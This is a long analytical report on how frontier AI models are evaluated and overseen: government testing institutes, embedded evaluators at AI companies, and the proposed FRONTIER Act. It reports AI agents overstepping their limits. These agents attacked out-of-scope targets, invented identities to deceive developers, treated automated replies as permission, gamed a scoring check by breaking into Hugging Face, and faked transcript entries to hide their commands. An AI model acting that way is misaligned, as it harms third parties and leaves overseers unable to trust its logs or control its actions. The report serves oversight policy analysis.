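NIST did not include the text of the agreements in its announcement. It gave no minimum testing period, did not say whether CAISI can see training data or a company's internal test results, and mentioned no way for CAISI to block a model. If the testers object, they can try to persuade the developer (NIST wrote of "driving voluntary product improvements"), and they can warn other agencies. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, used export controls to take two Anthropic models out of public use in June, but that power comes from trade law,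 not the testing agreements.

UK AISI works in much the same way. It lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, the institute gives its findings to the developers, who can then strengthen their safeguards before a wider release, but it does not approve or ban models.

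The public has seen much less of the test results than the developers have. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported in January 2026 that the institute had tested 22 models, which it did not name, but had published detailed evaluations of only two, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British and American institutes had tested both models jointly in late 2024. UK AISI published more in 2026, including results for named models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

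### Testing GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after an accident in its own laboratory. In an earlier exercise, the institute asked AI agents to break into three simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI says the testers switched off its model's cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits.

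Some agents targeted real people and organizations anyway, including one that created fake online identities to persuade a human to approve malicious code. OpenAI counted 19 such events, two involving its GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the others involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the programmer Simon Willison. He found the outcome unsurprising given the open internet connection and the missing filters. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told The Indian Express in August that the attacks had failed and that the institute had quickly stopped them.

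The accident shows a risk of giving evaluators deep access. Testers learn more from a model without safeguards, but they then have to contain it, and a government laboratory can fail to do so just as a company can. UK AISI has since changed its security arrangements.

For Astra, the institute also simulated the internet, so the model could not reach any live system. The institute tested a pre-release version, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarizes the results but does not give the number of days the institute had. The testers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people will install. Astra completed one against a target outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.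 During the runs, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

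The institute's main reservation was that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. Such signs could lead a model to attack more freely because the harm isn't real, or to behave better because it may be a test. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so some of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% could come from Astra succeeding where the older model would have tried and failed. The zero for GPT-5.5 means little without the number of runs.

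OpenAI had reached a more favorable conclusion in the system card it published with Astra on September 3, claiming that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Both results may be accurate, because ordinary coding work seldom gives a model a reason to attack anyone, while UK AISI gave the model a hacking task and removed the filters. A certifier would need the British result too, because it would conclude from OpenAI's figure alone that the new model was safer.

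OpenAI released Astra despite the finding. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI described independent evaluations showing the same kinds of behavior in the system card but left them out of the launch announcement. UK AISI published its account on September 28, more than three weeks later. The release may have been justified, since OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block such attacks. But OpenAI was judging its own safeguards, and UK AISI thought the model might also need to be isolated and monitored.

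### A warning after the launch

On December 1, UK AISI reported that in its latest test two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had spent five months building the network and had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the median took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

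The network had no human defenders and the models again lacked their usual safeguards, so the result doesn't mean that any customer could do the same to a real company. However, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, in The Straits Times, quotes the institute as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The institute had seen the models carry out original security research, which was new, and suspected that they could do more than the test had shown.

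The prime minister received UK AISI's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. UK AISI published the findings two weeks after the model went on sale. OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that customers got a version with stricter protections.

The test was still useful to the British government. Its National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A government that learns what a new model can do has time to protect its own hospitals and benefit offices, even if it can't delay the model. This early warning is a different benefit from certification, and a smaller one for anyone who can't repair their systems in two weeks.

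### The access dispute of September 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 for approved partners only. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test the model beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this when he wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had the model. He added that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

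Anthropic had also said publicly that only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. It was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, it said, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Both sides therefore confirmed that British testers lacked the model, but neither explained publicly whether Anthropic had chosen to exclude them or the White House had asked it to.

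On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

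The official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared new models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes the official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Presumably, either US agencies had finished with GPT-6 Astra before the British tested it, or the White House had applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested. UK AISI said only that it continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

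In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's newest. He did not list the others, so it was unclear from his statement whether Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1. As The Indian Express pointed out, ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Saying that the government "restored" access may therefore be too strong, although the December results show that OpenAI was still supplying models before release.

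Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so a British law requiring access, like an EU order, could have failed if the US government had told the companies not to share.

### Arguments for and against voluntary access

Voluntary testing can start sooner than testing required by law. UK AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, more than two years before the European Commission gained the power to order access to a model. CAISI signed agreements with three more companies in 2026 without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Testers can also change their methods as models change, whereas a regulator may have to amend its rules first.

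Companies may also be more candid with a tester who can't punish them. UK AISI has tried to defeat the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models, and a company might resist such a test if a bad result could stop a launch. The institute also helps companies fix the weaknesses it finds. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that the institute's testers had found a way around every system they tried, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one method that defeats a model's safety rules generally, had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit for this, because the companies were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons.

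The argument about candor is weakest when a company expects bad test results, because it then has the most to gain by keeping testers out. Volkswagen admitted to its defeat device only after regulators threatened to withhold its certificates, a threat that testers who need a company's agreement cannot make.

Emma Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a model review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. She also questions CAISI's independence, because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. That phrase alone doesn't prove bias, but a body that needs a company's goodwill to get the next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one. Outsiders can't check for this without knowing the agreement's terms.

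CAISI is also vulnerable to changes within the government. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May that CAISI had no permanent legal standing. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his post as director after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. The officials may have been right to worry about a conflict of interest, but an administration that can remove the head of a testing body so easily can also influence what the body tests.

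These objections support giving testers a firmer legal position, but they don't require ending cooperation. The NRC can refuse to license a reactor, yet it still talks to companies for months before they apply. A law could guarantee a minimum level of access and let testers and companies agree on more.

### US proposals for compulsory vetting

For a few weeks in 2026, the Trump administration appeared to be considering something close to certification. On May 4, the New York Times reported that the administration might create a working group to design a government review of new models before release. Under one option, intelligence and cybersecurity officials would oversee the review but would not necessarily be able to block a model. The newsletter article *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to FDA drug approval,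 with models going on sale only after safety testing.

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but canceled the ceremony, saying that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Compulsory vetting had apparently been dropped before the draft reached him, so The Next Web is probably wrong to describe it as a mandatory 90-day review. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the draft with the order Trump signed on June 2, lists only two notable differences: the maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary gained a consulting role. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) also calls the two versions nearly identical.

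Under the signed order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the voluntary framework covers, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The White House set no similar test for biological or chemical dangers, although CAISI examines models for both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI companies for money, while government agencies keep the final decision. TechTarget (2026) questions whether a company that sells to the government can really refuse a voluntary review.

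*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration finished the framework in August but would not disclose the measures it would use or the starting date. The administration also would not say who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but that doesn't explain why the government also withheld the basic procedure. A company would need to know the procedure to judge whether officials were treating it like its competitors.

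In September the administration moved further from compulsory testing by making an accord with six companies that relies on their own controls, outside auditors and board reviews. Trump called this approach "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts it with the June order, which had the government examine the models. At a meeting on December 3, the companies said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA. A federal task force announced in October is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI at about the same time.

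## Outside evaluators invited in by the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with people losing control of AI.

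### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices for the work reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. After they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. They had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

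The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms.

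The team still learned a great deal from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks in the test were impossible, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out the secret code that counted as proof of success, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face partly to find out more about that check. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never switched such a check on, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

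The agents often recognized that they were going too far, but this very rarely stopped them. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

The third visit made the findings much more reliable. For the first two, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third it received 1,196, picked by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The researchers then took 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organized much of the work.

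The agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the faked entries the team found were small, obvious tests. But a certifier who relies on a model's logs has to consider that the model may have altered them, which isn't a concern with an aircraft's flight recorder.

The researchers could not read everything, since many transcripts were millions of words long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had also powered about 5% of the attackers. These agents made mistakes. For example, one summary did not make clear that an attacker had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent description. The team noticed no lies from the agents but could not rule them out. Using another developer's model might have reduced that risk, but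 OpenAI would presumably have objected to sharing confidential transcripts with a competitor.

### What the terms left out

The agreement excluded several questions that a certifier would need to answer. The team did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes would help, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation's period ended on July 13, but agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after that. The Decoder reported that METR also wants investigations to look for root causes, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

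The researchers also had no mandate to ask whether the attack was part of a pattern. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may successfully dispute that number in court, but a regulator can't work out how many incidents there were from a report on one of them, even an excellent one.

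OpenAI's redactions probably did less damage than these limits on scope. Wijk and colleagues marked the important ones and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the team paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model. This was a more serious loss because that information could help others judge whether later models are likely to behave similarly.

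METR also depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers knew that their report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this had affected their judgment when drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. NRC inspectors don't face this pressure because nuclear plants can't refuse inspections.

### Anthropic and Accenture

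Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems and staff, so they don't have to wait to be invited after something goes wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on September 12 to bring them in. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk-evaluation teams. They could talk directly to employees and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable.

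The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that these evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. He compared them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors work for a regulator and the bank can't replace them, whereas Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and can negotiate their terms.

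OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Six days after Amodei's promise, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether models behave as their developers intend (alignment). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak to staff. They can also report incidents and inform the public. However, Anthropic said there were still no standards for what evaluators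 should see or how they should report their findings.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. It remains unclear how either side could end the arrangement, or whether Accenture would be protected if it published something damaging.

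Accenture has other business to lose by offending Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced that the two were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter saying that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, a standard Accenture appears not to meet. Its size gives it some protection, since it could survive losing a client more easily than a small firm that only evaluates AI.

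METR has no such business, and says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. In September, Anthropic and METR were discussing using METR's own money for some of the embedded work. But AFP noted that critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

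| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and versions saved during training, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
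| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

This is far more access than a public chat window offers. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and Apollo can see whether OpenAI's monitors flagged anything. Both will work with material that outside testers of earlier models seldom saw.

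The assessors still have much less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with doubts about a model might well keep quiet. Boeing's engineers faced a similar obstacle when they had to report their conversations with the FAA.

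OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and in many cases it approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had said in October that outside researchers should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

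OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list. A pilot is also a sensible way to test whether the security arrangements work. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI is keeping its own safety commitments, which was a central purpose of the evaluators Amodei had described.

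OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, which both sides hope to follow with about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. OpenAI can therefore replace an assessor it finds too critical without dismissing it, by letting the contract run out and choosing another.

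In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the firings, evaluators can't learn much from employees who think they could be fired for talking to them.

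### The dispute over publication

On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on October 5, more than three weeks after Amodei had promised the opposite. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

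The companies fear that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since an embedded team may see unreleased models and training methods, and competitors are likely to hire the same evaluators because few are qualified. Watching the team would make leaks harder, but it would also show the company what the team suspects.

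Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models operated. If this exception covered Faculty, the first firm Anthropic had chosen to embed, it would be a large one. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

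Evaluators object that the company decides what counts as confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the labs consider crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk. The missing details about the research model in the Hugging Face investigation are an example. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". If they publish something the company dislikes, they may not be invited back. The researchers' letter, which more than 200 people had signed by October, therefore asks for protection from retaliation as well as independent control of findings.

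Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI was a compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

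This makes it harder for OpenAI to withhold a result unnoticed. Readers would know that something was missing and roughly how much it mattered. But they still couldn't judge the missing evidence, and a company could make a damaging report much weaker by removing the details that made it convincing. Transluce's position is weaker in one respect, since thezvi reports that it won't be able to publish results about internal-only models. Most of the models in the most serious incident of 2026 were internal-only.

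### What continuing access gains and costs

An evaluator who is already inside a company can notice a problem before it becomes an accident. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved in the July attack had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. The investigators arrived in late July, too late to prevent the attack. An outsider who already had access to the training records might have raised the alarm two months before it, though this is far from certain, because the outsider would also have needed to see why the boards were dangerous.

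Embedded evaluators can also learn which questions to ask. Someone who reads training records and talks to engineers every week is more likely than an occasional visitor to hear about a model's equivalent of MCAS. They can also compare the company's safety reports with what its staff are doing.

The same closeness makes it harder for evaluators to be independent. Like resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, they may grow too friendly with the people they assess. They may also accept the company's view of which risks are realistic, or hope for a job there. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may help with individual evaluators, but an organization that needs OpenAI's consent for its next assessment is still dependent on the company.

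For this reason, who has the power to end an evaluator's access probably matters more than how friendly the evaluator and the company become. A resident inspector who annoys a plant's managers still keeps their access. An embedded evaluator has that security only if a contract or the law provides it, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would.

### What the White House accord adds

The signatories of the White House accord of September 29 promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The accord therefore extends outside review to companies that had not joined Amodei and Altman in promising embedded evaluators.

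The accord asks for much less than they did. It is one page long and, as Reuters noted, does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could satisfy it by bringing in evaluators to study a model during training, or by having an accounting firm check that its safety committee meets. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the companies face no legal penalty for breaking it.

OpenAI says its four pilots support its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds it plausible that the pilots satisfy the accord, but not that they satisfy Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access. Before the December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor, each signatory has to decide what its auditor may see and publish.

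## The FRONTIER Act and licensed private verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would take much of that decision away from the largest AI companies. Each company would have to hire a government-licensed private assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization (IVO), and give that assessor access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

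Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would not create a certificate. A company could release a new model before its verifier had examined it, and a bad report would not by itself take the model off the market.

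### Who would need a verifier

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI development spending over the same period | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
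| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed verifier |

To count as large or very large, a company must meet both the revenue and the spending test, counting its affiliates. A lab that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but had no revenue would fall in neither category, so it would not need an auditor or a verifier. It would still have to report incidents, and the government could still stop its model in an emergency. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the bill, defends the thresholds on the grounds that they spare startups and reach only the handful of companies with the most powerful models.

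The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a dangerous model may one day need fewer than 10^26 operations. Congress would then have to pass another law to cover it.

The yearly auditor would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework, the company's monitoring and its fixes are good enough. The verifier's work would also cover models the company uses only internally.

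"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

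That standard leaves a verifier a great deal of room. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $30 billion a year, and a verifier puts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1%. The expected loss is:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

By this simple calculation, the model passes. A second verifier who puts the chance at 5% gets an expected loss of $50 billion and fails it. Nobody can measure such probabilities well, and the company will usually have the most optimistic estimate of the benefits. The NRC's goal of less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years is also hard to check, but it doesn't allow a reactor to run a higher risk just because its electricity is valuable.

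### How verifiers would get and lose licenses

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would check that a developer had fixed a problem. To grant a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

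The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if the plan proved misleading, or if the verifier materially failed to follow it, lost its independence, or used obsolete methods. The verifier would also lose its license if a model it had verified fell short of the bill's standard, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

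The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have a year from the first license to retain a verifier, which would have up to six months to report. Even if the first license were issued the day the rules were due, the first report might not arrive until two years after the bill became law.

### What a verifier could see

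Section 5(e) gives the verifier "timely access upon request to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information it reasonably needs. This is much broader than the access assessors had in OpenAI's pilots, where OpenAI could withhold information on intellectual property grounds. A company that refused could face a court order to comply and a fine of up to $1 million per day for each violation, or up to $365 million for a single violation lasting a year.

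The company could impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. For example, it might make the verifier read training records on a company computer in a locked room. If a rule materially limited what the verifier could examine, the verifier would have to describe the limit in its report. This seems a sensible compromise, because the government would learn about a restriction even if nobody had yet proved it unreasonable.

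The wording is weaker on access to the model. "Systems" plausibly includes a model's weights and the ability to fine-tune it, but a company could argue that queries are all a verifier reasonably needs. A later section, which would stop states from making their own access rules, lists "model weights, training data, source code, evaluation results" among the things a state might demand. Copying that list into section 5(e) would prevent many disputes. The bill also sets no minimum computing power for the verifier's tests.

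### One assessment from start to finish

A verifier could report as often as it thought the risks required, but at least every six months. Suppose it finds that a company's monitors would not notice AI agents setting up unauthorized message boards, and it recommends a new alarm. If everyone takes as long as the bill allows, the assessment ends like this:

| Day | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. |
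| 14 | The company tells the verifier in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the alarm. |
| 21 | The verifier gives the company a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. |
| 30 | The company sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the opinion. It also publishes a summary of the verifier's findings and a redacted copy of the original report. |

Sending the report to the company and the regulator at the same time is a good protection, because the company can't withhold a finding or replace it with a milder summary. The FAA got only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis for MCAS.

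Fourteen days is a short time to repair a complicated monitoring system, so many companies would probably reply with a plan, and the verifier would have to judge that rather than a finished repair. Six months could pass before the verifier's next regular report showed whether the system worked. However, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to check that a company has made its fixes, to reproduce a verifier's findings, or to respond to a significant change in risk, such as after an incident or a major change to a model. The bill seems to let the Under Secretary use a different licensed verifier for this, which would give the government a second opinion, much as EASA provided one on the 737 MAX.

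Between reports, the verifier would have to send a supplemental report within seven days if new information showed that an earlier favorable finding no longer held. The company would have seven days to reply to the verifier, and the verifier would have another seven to give its opinion. The Under Secretary would receive the company's response and the verifier's opinion within 21 days after the company got the supplemental report. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

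The public would see less. A company could redact its published copy to protect trade secrets, security, public safety or personal information, as long as it described and justified what it removed. The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could object that a redaction was too broad. The Under Secretary would compare the redacted copy with the original and decide within 30 days. But the company would not have to publish the supplemental reports or the verifier's opinion on the company's fixes, so readers might learn that a model had a problem without learning that the response was inadequate.

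### What the government could do

The Commerce Department would have much weaker rights to examine a company than the verifier:

| Right | Verifier | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering data | Direct access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems | The verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials, plus incident and risk reports from the company |
| Testing | Its own tests, through its access to the company's systems | Can order another assessment, but has no right to test the model itself |
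| Choice of evaluator | Needs a license and a contract with the company | Grants and revokes licenses, but does not choose the company's regular verifier |
| Fixes | Recommends them and judges the company's response | Can restrict a model until a company makes them, but only in an emergency |
| Stopping a model | Must refer an imminent catastrophic risk | Can suspend development, release or internal use |

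The department could therefore ask for the verifier's supporting materials, but it would have no clear right under the bill to get a training log from the company if the verifier had never requested it. Government testers would also still have to rely on voluntary agreements such as CAISI's. The department would need a verifier that asked companies for the right information, since it couldn't easily get that information itself.

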